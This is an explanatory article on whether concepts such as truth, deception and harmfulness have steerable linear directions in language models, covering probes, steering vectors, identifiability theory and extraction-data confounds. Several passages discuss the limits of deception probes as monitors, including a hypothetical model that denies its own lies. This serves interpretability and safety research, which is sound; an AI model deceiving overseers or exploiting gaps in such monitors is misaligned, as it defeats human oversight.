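# When Data Diversity Gives Safety-Relevant Concepts Their Own Steerable Direction in Language Models

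## Concepts as directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises those lists in stages until it can give a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, French text might lie to one side and English text to the other. If deception or harmfulness had its own direction, developers could watch for it while a model runs, or push the model away from it. Data strongly affects whether such a direction exists and whether anyone can find it without also picking up other concepts.

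### From text to a probability

Each stage of revision is called a layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and after each one it holds 4,096 numbers for every token of the text. This list of numbers is called the activation, or representation, and is written as the vector h. Researchers often use the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.

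The activation after the last layer has a special role, and theorists call it the embedding of the text, f(x). (Elsewhere the same word names the vectors that enter the first layer.) The model also stores one vector for each token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding g(y). To score y as the next token, the model takes the dot product of the two: it multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, here in the notation of Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*:

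p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′.

In a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens, the text "Long live the" has the embedding (2, 1), and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen" and (−1, 0) for "table". The dot products are 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which normalize to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

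### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. The idea goes back to the word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was nearly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The pattern was inconsistent even then. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

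Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis its formal statement. For them a concept is any factor that can vary in isolation, such as the language of an output or the sex of the person it describes. They found three ideas under the one name:

- A concept is the difference between paired words or texts. The members of a contrast pair differ in that concept only, and the differences all point the same way.
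- A concept is the weights of a probe, a linear formula that estimates the concept's value from an activation.
- A concept is a steering vector, which changes the concept in the output, and no other concept, when someone adds it to an activation.

Park and colleagues proved that differences between word unembeddings correspond to probes, and differences between text embeddings to steering vectors. In the toy model, the unembedding of "queen" minus that of "king" is (−1, 1). Its dot product with the embedding (2, 1) is −1, which is the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king". Subtracting the embedding of "He is the monarch of England" from that of "She is the monarch of England" gives a steering vector. Adding this vector to another embedding raises the odds of female words and, if the pair's embeddings differ only in sex, leaves unchanged every concept that can vary independently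 of sex. Such a steering vector has a positive dot product with its own concept's word-pair direction and a zero dot product with the word-pair directions of those other concepts.

One concept therefore has two vectors, which can point in different directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, attribute this to the vectors being different kinds of object. A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, while a probe turns an activation into a score. Multiplying one coordinate of the activations by ten makes every step along it ten times longer, but a probe then needs a weight ten times smaller on that coordinate to give the same score. Code stores both as lists of the same length, which hides the difference. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Next-token training does not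 determine which inner product to use, for reasons given by the identifiability theorems. The two vectors coincide under the inner product that Park and colleagues chose, which makes independently variable concepts perpendicular and which they estimated from the covariance of the unembeddings.

They tested the idea on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical or lexical. For 26 of the 27, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction had no predictive power on that task. When they steered the embedding of "Long live the" more strongly, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped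 out of the top five.

Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. They also note that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experimenters keep finding the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch. Some concepts have no single direction. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept has a direction, but the weak form, that some concepts do, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers state the claim for a specific concept, layer, model and dataset.

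### A probe that reads well and steers badly

Outside the last layer, researchers use labelled example texts to find a concept's direction. A linear probe computes the score w·h + b and classifies a text by whether the score exceeds zero. Logistic regression, the usual method, chooses w and b so that the scores predict the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means vector, v = μ₁ − μ₀, is the average activation of the texts with the concept minus the average activation of the texts without it, and can be computed without such fitting. Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength.

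Suppose now that truth moves an activation along (1, 0) and that formality, an unrelated concept, moves it along (1, 1). Four texts combine truth (+1) or falsehood (−1) with a formal (+3) or informal (−3) style:

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, −1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (4, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| True, informal | (−2, −3) | 1 | −2 |
| False, formal | (2, 3) | −1 | 2 |
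| False, informal | (−4, −3) | −1 | −4 |

A probe with weights (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly because it is perpendicular to the formality direction, so formality doesn't affect the score. But (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus once (1, 1), so steering with it raises truth by two units and lowers formality by one. The difference of means is (2, 0), and steering with it changes only truth. However, it separates the classes less well, since the false formal text scores above the true informal one. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, is only 0.75, against 1 for the probe.

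Truth and formality are uncorrelated in these four texts. The problem arises only because their directions are not perpendicular, which is expected in a model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition). Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this weakness of logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth* and measured its consequences. They took directions from statements about cities and used them to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

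A difference of this kind could arise simply because one vector disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ruled that out by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they defined as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They also filled in the ground between the two vectors with the family

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

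where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class and I the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for how the examples spread, as a good probe must; a very large λ gives back the difference of means. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and the difference of means 0.60–0.89. For truthfulness, though, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

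The gap also appears in a larger model and with a more practical target. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes an attempt to make Llama-3.1-70B call external tools less often. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.000, but steering with it left average tool use at 1.235. Steering with a difference-of-means vector of the same length reduced it to 0.235.

### Four claims about a direction

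Saying that a model has a "truth direction" or "deception direction" can mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the concept can be read linearly, that its direction is unique, that the model uses the direction, or that moving along it changes only that concept.

Linear readability takes the least evidence to establish. A linear probe that does well on new texts is enough, though the result holds only for that layer and that definition of the concept. Changing the definition can change the result. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes scored 62–75% when distinguishing black discs from white, but 99% when distinguishing "mine" from "yours".

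Even when a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, many different directions may work equally well. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, at least 3,096 independent directions are perpendicular to every example, and adding any of them to the probe's weights leaves its scores on those examples unchanged. A difference of means gives a single direction, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction from a finite set of contrasting texts can include other factors that occur together with the target. A concept is isolable when its direction can be recovered, up to scale, with no other concept mixed in.

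To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a truth probe's direction from the activations flipped the model's behaviour on about 18% of statements. The direction therefore had some effect, but on most statements the model's answer stayed the same without it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering by small amounts along a direction that perfectly separated true from false statements had no orderly effect on truthful answering. This null result is weak evidence because the model gave no truthful answers in that setting before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

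A concept is steerable when moving activations along a direction raises or lowers it in the output with little change to anything else. Steering for safety depends on that last condition, which is the hardest to support. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies language models' failures at medical questions, estimates that 88% of the signal separating its contrasted cases also served the task. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that measuring side effects on neutral sentences, as they do, could miss such damage.

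Steering toward a concept can sometimes work even when decoders fail to read that concept from the model. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used difference-of-means vectors to steer six models on 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms. He also checked whether the models' own unembeddings, applied to earlier layers, could pick out the right answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but this readout failed. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in five of those ten, and no decoder he tried could find it in the rest.

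### Training data and extraction data

Training data is the text the model learned from in pretraining or fine-tuning, and it affects whether the model has a direction for a concept. Extraction data is the set of examples a researcher later uses to fit a probe or compute a steering vector, and it determines which direction the researcher finds.

In the theory of training, the "diversity condition" concerns the vectors of the finished model. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) require enough tokens for the differences between their unembeddings to span the whole representation space. "Span condition" would be a plainer name, since the requirement is about dimensions and doesn't directly call for varied topics or viewpoints. Liu and colleagues regard it as mild because random initialisation and training almost never produce vectors that violate it.

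Extraction data is diverse when other concepts vary independently of the target. If, in the earlier example of truth and formality, three quarters of the true texts are formal and three quarters of the false ones are informal, the difference of means becomes (5, 3). This is twice the truth direction plus three times the formality direction, so steering with it changes formality more than truth. The model is unchanged, but in this sample formality is a confound, a property that varies together with the target. The probe (1, −1) still classifies every text correctly, so the confound can't be detected from the probe's accuracy.

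Marks and Tegmark countered one such confound by adding negated statements to their city data. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. With the negations included, the effect of the logistic-regression direction on LLaMA-2-13B rose from 0.13 to 0.33, and the effect of the difference-of-means direction rose from 0.77 to 0.85.

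Language and grammatical gender suit these methods because people agree on the labels and can often change either property while keeping the rest of a sentence the same. Deception lacks agreed labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that an apparent lie may be a trained reflex, a role that the prompt assigned, or an honest report of a belief that the prompt altered. Harmfulness usually occurs with particular topics and hostile wording, and in chat models with a refusal, so a collection of harmful requests varies several concepts at once.

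## What next-token prediction determines about a model's representations

Training optimizes a language model's next-token predictions and constrains its activations only indirectly. Two models could therefore make identical predictions but represent concepts differently, and a truth direction found in one might have no counterpart in the other. Identifiability theory describes how much such models can differ. A property of a model is identifiable if the predictions determine it up to a stated ambiguity, such as scale. The predictions determine the activations after the last layer up to an invertible linear map, provided that the model's vectors span the space available to them.

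### From equal predictions to equal representations

The model again has the form p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the embedding f(x) and the unembedding g(y) both have d dimensions. Only comparisons between tokens affect the probabilities, so theorists pick an arbitrary reference token y₀ and work with the differences g(y) − g(y₀). The span condition requires the embeddings of all texts to span all d dimensions, and the unembedding differences to do the same. Vectors span a space if weighted sums of them can reach every point in it. Spanning d dimensions takes at least d differences, and so at least d + 1 tokens. The toy model with "king" at (1, 0), "queen" at (0, 1) and "table" at (−1, 0) has three tokens, the minimum for two dimensions. Its differences from "king" are (−1, 1) and (−2, 0), which span the plane.

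Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved what follows from this condition for a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. Suppose that the model (f, g) meets the span condition, and that a second model (f′, g′) with the same d gives every token the same probability after every text. The proof needs only linear algebra:

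1. Divide p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x) and take the logarithm. The softmax denominator cancels, which leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Since the two models' probabilities agree, this equals f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
2. Choose d tokens whose differences in the first model are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same tokens the columns of L′. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
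3. L has an inverse because its columns are independent. Hence f(x) = B f′(x), where B = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same matrix for every text.
4. The embeddings f(x) span all d dimensions, and each of them is B times some vector. B therefore flattens no dimension, and it has an inverse.
5. Putting f(x) = B f′(x) back into step 1 gives g(y) − g(y₀) = (Bᵀ)⁻¹(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma assumed that L′ has an inverse as well. Marconato and colleagues' version requires only one of the two models to meet the span condition.

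The toy model shows how representations can change while predictions stay the same. If we replace every embedding (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every unembedding (a, b) with (a, b − a), "Long live the" moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1), "king" moves to (1, −1), "table" moves to (−1, 1), and "queen" stays at (0, 1). The dot products for "king", "queen" and "table" are still 2, 1 and −2, so their probabilities are still about 72%, 27% and 1%. Every other dot product is also unchanged, so no experiment on the outputs could tell the two models apart.

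If a concept is linearly readable from the last layer of one model, it is also linearly readable from the last layer of every equivalent model. Suppose a probe with weights w reads the concept from the first model. Then w·f(x) = (Bᵀw)·f′(x), so a probe with weights Bᵀw gives the same score on every text in the second model.

Real training runs never produce exactly equal predictions, but their representations can still come close to the theorem's conclusion. Roeder and colleagues trained two word-prediction networks with two-dimensional representations on the same corpus. The two sets of embeddings looked different, but a linear map fitted after training aligned them. The researchers report that the match improves with more data, larger networks and longer training.

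### When the vectors leave a dimension unused

A model with a three-token vocabulary shows why the condition matters. Marconato and colleagues give the tokens the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from the first token are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only the vertical dimension. A text with embedding (a, b) gives the tokens scores of a, a + b and a − b. The softmax cancels a because it is added to all three scores. With b = 1, the probabilities are about 24%, 67% and 9% for any value of a.

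Next-token prediction therefore leaves a unconstrained. In the counterexample, a second model adds a rapidly oscillating cosine term to a and leaves b unchanged. The two models make identical predictions, but no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. If a encoded a concept in the first model, a linear probe could read it there but might fail in the second.

Marconato and colleagues also characterized when two models make the same predictions, whether or not the span condition holds, by separating the part of each vector that affects the predictions from the part that does not. If P_F is the projection onto the span of the embeddings and P_G is the projection onto the span of the unembedding differences, then the embeddings affect the predictions only through their component in the image of P_F P_G. The unembedding differences affect them only through their component in a matching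 subspace of equal dimension. Two models make the same predictions if and only if these components are related by invertible linear maps, matched so as to preserve the dot products, and the rest of each vector is unconstrained.

The number of dimensions that matter, called the effective complexity, is the same in all equivalent models. In the three-token example it is one, although the vectors have two coordinates. Unlike the original, this version of the theorem also applies to comparisons between models of different widths, but the models must still share a vocabulary.

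### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

A linear property seen in one model could be a consequence of its predictions or a peculiarity of that model. To tell these apart, Marconato and colleagues define concepts through questions. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and append a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model linearly represents the query if

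f(s + q) = R f(s) + r for every text s,

where s + q is the text followed by the query, and R and r are a fixed matrix and vector. The equation only has to hold in the part of the space that distinguishes the possible answers. When it holds, a linear probe on f(s) gives the same odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give after processing the question.

Under the span condition, if one model has this property, every model with the same predictions has it too. This is because substituting f = B f′ into the equation gives f′(s + q) = B⁻¹RB f′(s) + B⁻¹r, which has the same form with a different matrix and vector. Without the span condition, the result still holds for properties that involve only the components that affect predictions. A property that involves the other components can be present in one model and absent from another with the same predictions.

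Within the subspace that affects predictions, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the first pair are the same multiple of the log-odds of the second after every text. The model's predictions therefore determine whether the steps are parallel in that subspace. Outside it, the two steps can differ by any amount.

In practice, researchers see parallel steps when they plot the main axes of variation of the whole vectors, where large free distortions would hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models in use may meet the span condition, or that the training algorithm and architecture may favour models with little distortion. Their theorem doesn't establish which explanation is correct or why linear properties arise.

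This definition is a problem for deception, because a probe that meets it perfectly reproduces the model's own answer to the query. If a model answers "no" whenever someone asks whether its previous statement was a lie, the probe will reproduce that denial. Detecting deception therefore requires a concept defined by something other than the answers the model would give about itself.

### Representations as mixtures of log-probabilities

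Liu and colleagues tried to connect the representation to the concepts behind the text. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c generates both the text and the next token:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), where the sum runs over every configuration c.

A configuration fixes all the concepts at once, for example "French, formal and true". The concepts may influence one another in any pattern. For a perfectly trained model they derive

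f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket is a list of each configuration's log-probability given the text. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all texts. If two texts differ in a single yes-or-no concept and leave little doubt about any concept, the difference between their embeddings lies along a direction specific to that concept. Adding a multiple of this direction to an embedding shifts the concept's log-probabilities, which a linear classifier can read from the embedding. The three versions of the linear representation hypothesis (differences between pairs, probes and steering vectors) would then all come from A.

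Besides the span condition, the approximation requires that the text and the next token together almost reveal the configuration, so that ε, the probability that the most likely configuration is wrong, tends to zero. The d + 1 tokens used to build L must also carry nearly the same information about the concepts. Specifically, the total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀), which is half the sum of the absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Finally, a "coverage" condition requires that, for a given text, swapping one of these tokens for another changes the log-probability of every configuration by at most δ, which must also tend to zero.

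Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild because each concept corresponds to many tokens. The condition on total variation looks demanding to me as stated, because "he" and "she" could hardly both be among the chosen tokens.

If two tokens give almost the same information about the concepts, by Bayes' rule the concepts have little effect on which of the two is more likely. The entries of A come from these differences between tokens, so the condition that removes the error term also tends to shrink the term of interest.

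The requirement that text reveal its concepts is a particular problem for deception. Whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on the speaker's intent, which Liu and colleagues mention as something that can shape a sentence without being observable in it. The approximation is therefore likely to be poor for deception, the concept that matters most here.

Their tests support the theorem only loosely. In simulations with randomly generated concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theorem predicts. For real models, from the Pythia and LLaMA-2 families, they reused the 27 mostly grammatical and lexical contrasts of Park and colleagues. They multiplied a matrix of representation differences by a matrix of classifier weights, with one row or column per concept, and the product was close to the identity matrix.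 They call this an indirect validation, but the test is lenient because they trained each classifier on the same pairs that supplied the differences, which favours large values on the diagonal. The other values would tend to be small anyway, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Even if the formula is exact, it describes a mixture. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 configurations, but Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,096 numbers per token, so the embedding can't determine the whole list. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a shorter version whose list contains the log-probabilities of individual concepts, 40 entries in this example. This version requires that the text alone leave almost no uncertainty about any concept.

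They describe undoing the mixture as ill-posed, since many combinations of concepts and mixing matrices produce the same representations. It is even harder when there are more concepts than dimensions. They therefore assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text. They compared the resulting features with the estimates of supervised classifiers on the 27 contrasts, in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best variant reached correlations of about 0.70–0.80. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool that rebuilds activations from a few active features, reached about 0.60–0.70. Next-token prediction and the span condition yield only the mixture. Separating it into concepts depends on the added sparsity assumption, and singling out one concept requires further conditions on how the data vary.

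### When predictions are only nearly equal

In practice the theorem is useful only if models with nearly equal predictions have nearly equivalent representations. The usual measure of the difference between two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee nearly equivalent representations.

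The construction starts with a model whose unembeddings all have length ρ and point in different directions. The embeddings form clusters, one around the direction of each token. A second model is made by shuffling the tokens among the directions and moving each cluster along with its token. Every text still has the same most likely next token, but the clusters have new neighbours, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map undoes the change. As ρ grows, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same token, so the KL divergence between their predictions tends to zero even though the embeddings don't change.

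In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of vectors, never exceeded 0.001.

The reason is that step 2 of the proof recovers f(x) from the log-odds of d + 1 tokens, most of which are very unlikely after any given text. Changing a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion shifts its log-odds by almost 7, but hardly affects the KL divergence, which weights each token by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues point out that language often leaves only a few plausible next tokens, so this could well happen in language models.

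A similar reshuffling occurred in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one training run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, which shows that equally good models can have different representations. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the example doesn't show that ordinary training can produce different representations in models with nearly identical predictions. The networks also had only two-dimensional representations, which leaves little room for ten classes. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations.

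A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax, after shifting them to average zero for each text. The squared logit distance D² is the squared difference between the two models' logits, summed over tokens and averaged over texts. They proved that

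mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ),

where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. Roughly, μ measures how much the logits vary along the dimension in which they vary least. They also proved that if one model encodes a concept linearly, a linear probe on the other can recover it with an error proportional to at most D².

A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance D only if no token has a very low probability. When every probability is at least τ, the bound is D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.001 allows D² to be as large as about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound gives no meaningful control in practice.

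The difference matters in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In one test, the teachers classified synthetic bird images and also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear probes on their representations identified the attribute barely better than chance (about 3%). Probes on students trained to match the logits came within 17 percentage points of the teacher. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.515 for students trained on KL divergence and about 0.77 for those trained on logits.

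These were image models, and on the bird images the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of their advantage may come from easier optimisation. Still, a developer who has validated a deception probe on a teacher has no theoretical reason to expect an equivalent probe to exist for a student that matches only the teacher's likely outputs.

### A condition about rank

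The span condition concerns the rank of two sets of vectors. Liu and colleagues, following Roeder and colleagues, argue that randomly initialised vectors almost never violate it. This argument holds if there are enough tokens, as there usually are. Nielsen and colleagues compare GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 with representation dimensions in the thousands. By the same argument, the unembeddings meet the condition before the network has processed any text, and they would also meet it in a network trained only on recipes. Meeting the span condition is therefore not evidence that a model's training data contained deceptive text or that the model has a direction for deception.

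The content of the training data matters through the assumption that the two models agree. The proof treats each text separately, so it establishes f(x) = B f′(x) only for texts on which the models' predictions match. Training pushes models toward agreement on the kinds of text in the data. If the data include no deceptive dialogue, two models could agree on everything else and still have unrelated embeddings for deceptive dialogue, even if the span condition is satisfied.

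Even with full rank, the theorem guarantees little about a concept stored mainly along a dimension where the logits hardly vary. In that case, μ is close to zero, and the lower bound on the canonical correlation falls below zero even for models with very similar logits.

### Angles depend on the inner product

An invertible linear map preserves straight lines, parallel steps and linear separability, but it can change lengths and angles. In the toy model, the angle between the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "table" is 45° (a cosine similarity of 0.71). In the equivalent model, with its transformed unembeddings, the angle is about 18° (0.95), although every prediction is the same. So researchers who report that two concept directions are nearly perpendicular are describing the model's coordinates as well as its predictions.

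In the earlier example, truth moved activations along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), and a probe with weights (1, −1) classified perfectly but steered badly. The map from (a, b) to (a + b, b) produces this arrangement from one where truth lies along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1). In those original coordinates, the probe's weights are (1, 0), and steering with them changes only truth. If the activations are last-layer embeddings, both arrangements can give the same predictions, so the predictions don't determine whether the probe steers cleanly.

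A difference of means avoids the problem because it is the difference between two average embeddings. Adding it therefore has the same effect on the predictions in every equivalent model, and that includes the effect of any confounds it contains.

Angles are defined only relative to an inner product. Park and colleagues estimated one from the covariance of the unembeddings. When the coordinates change, this covariance changes with them, so the angles stay the same. In both versions of the toy model, this inner product gives an angle of 60° between the two steps. An inner product based on the covariance of the embeddings is equally stable but can give different angles. The predictions therefore rule out the ordinary dot product as a neutral choice, but they don't determine which inner product should replace it.

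Ordinary angles may still be worth taking seriously. Nielsen and colleagues cite an argument by Kornblith and others that similarity measures should ignore rotations, because gradient descent behaves the same way in rotated coordinates, but not stretching, because the relative scales of activations matter for a task. If training reliably favours some coordinates over others, angles could be reproducible across runs. That would be a property of the training algorithm, and researchers would have to establish it by experiment.

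### Middle layers

The proofs apply only to the last layer because they depend on the dot product between f(x) and g(y). A middle layer's activations pass through further nonlinear layers before reaching the output, and if those layers are flexible enough, they can undo any invertible distortion, including a nonlinear one. A concept could therefore be linearly readable at layer 16 of one model but not at layer 16 of another model with identical predictions.

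Real transformers restrict what the later layers can undo, but nobody has used this restriction to prove a comparable theorem. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate representations as an open problem, and their 2026 paper again covers only the final embeddings and unembeddings. Most probes and steering vectors for truth, deception and refusal use middle layers, so the evidence for those directions comes from experiments.

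## What variation in the data separates one concept from another

A model's predictions determine its last-layer activations only up to an invertible linear map, and such a map can mix any concept with any other. To find a direction for deception alone, researchers need extraction data in which deception varies separately from what usually accompanies it. How much separation they need depends on what they know about each example. Theorists have proved conditions for datasets selected by concept and for pairs of texts in which several unknown concepts change. The argument for contrast pairs, the most common kind of extraction data, is less formal.

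### Why unlabelled texts are not enough

Suppose that falsehood and formality have values z₁ and z₂ that vary independently from text to text, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u and v are also independent and standard normal. Any account of how texts arise from z₁ and z₂ has a counterpart based on u and v that gives every text the same probability. No amount of unlabelled text could therefore show that u and v are the wrong variables, even though each mixes falsehood and formality in equal parts.

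When independent variables are not normally distributed, linear mixtures of them are usually dependent, and this dependence gives some evidence about the original variables. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this evidence is not enough when the mixing can be nonlinear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. In the paper's experiments, the training methods produced the properties they were designed to encourage, but without labels there seemed to be no way to tell which trained models had separated the factors.

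### What averaging over contrast pairs removes

Researchers can supply the missing information with contrast pairs, by averaging the difference in activation between true and false answers to the same questions. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why this works. The difference within one pair contains the change in truth along with changes in names, length, tone and much else. If the pairs are varied enough, the unrelated changes point in different directions and cancel in the average, while the change in truth remains because it is the same in every pair. The paper calls this argument heuristic and makes no formal claim for it.

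A simple model shows how fast the noise cancels. Each difference is the sum of a concept vector of length 1 and a noise vector of length 5, which is orthogonal to the concept and points in a new random direction for every pair. After N pairs, the average noise has a length of about 5/√N, so the cosine similarity between the average difference and the concept vector is about 1/√(1 + 25/N). A confound would add a vector that is the same in every pair, for example if every false answer, and no true one, came with a role-play instruction. If that vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to the concept, the cosine similarity falls to about 1/√(2 + 25/N).

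| Number of pairs | Cosine without a confound | Cosine with a confound in every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.71 |

With the confound, the cosine can't exceed 0.71, and steering with the average changes role-play as much as it changes truth. Checking whether the vector is stable wouldn't reveal the problem, because vectors computed separately from two halves of the 10,000 confounded pairs would have a cosine above 0.99.

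The confound cancels when its average change across the pairs is zero. This happens if the role-play instruction accompanies the false answer in half of the pairs and the true answer in the other half, even though every pair still differs in two concepts. If the instruction appears only with the false answer, in half of the pairs, half of the confound's change remains in the average and the cosine levels off at 0.89.

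The noise must also be independent from pair to pair. If 10,000 pairs are generated from 100 templates, and all pairs from one template share the same unrelated change, the average is only as good as one from 100 pairs, with a cosine of 0.89.

Averaging can even isolate a concept better than the steering vector that Rajendran and colleagues describe as ideal. They represent a concept by a matrix A that maps an activation h to the concept's value, so that Ah = b₀ for false texts and Ah = b₁ for true ones. Their ideal steering vector is A⁺(b₁ − b₀), where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. This is the shortest vector that changes truth from b₀ to b₁, and it leaves unchanged any concept whose probe is orthogonal to the truth probe. But whether two probes are orthogonal depends on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example, the probes for truth and formality are not orthogonal, and the formula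 gives (1, −1), which lowers formality as it raises truth. The average difference changes only truth.

The experiment used LLaMA-7B and the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. It built on Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method that adds a vector to selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The table shows side effects as the loss in predicting text and the KL divergence between next-token predictions before and after steering.

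| Steering vector | Accuracy | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no truth labels | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Average difference | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Weighted average difference | 29.5% | 2.61 | 0.41 |

The weighted average in the last row is their own proposal. They reasoned that each pair should contain the same change in truth, so any weighted average would preserve it, and they gave more weight to pairs whose questions resembled the one the model was answering. However, concentrating the weight on a few similar pairs leaves less variety to cancel the unrelated changes.

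Accuracy and disturbance both increase down the table. Raising the loss from 2.16 to 2.61 makes the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, about 57% higher. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, but this experiment did not, so the average difference may outperform the probe weights because it pushes the model harder, not because its direction is cleaner.

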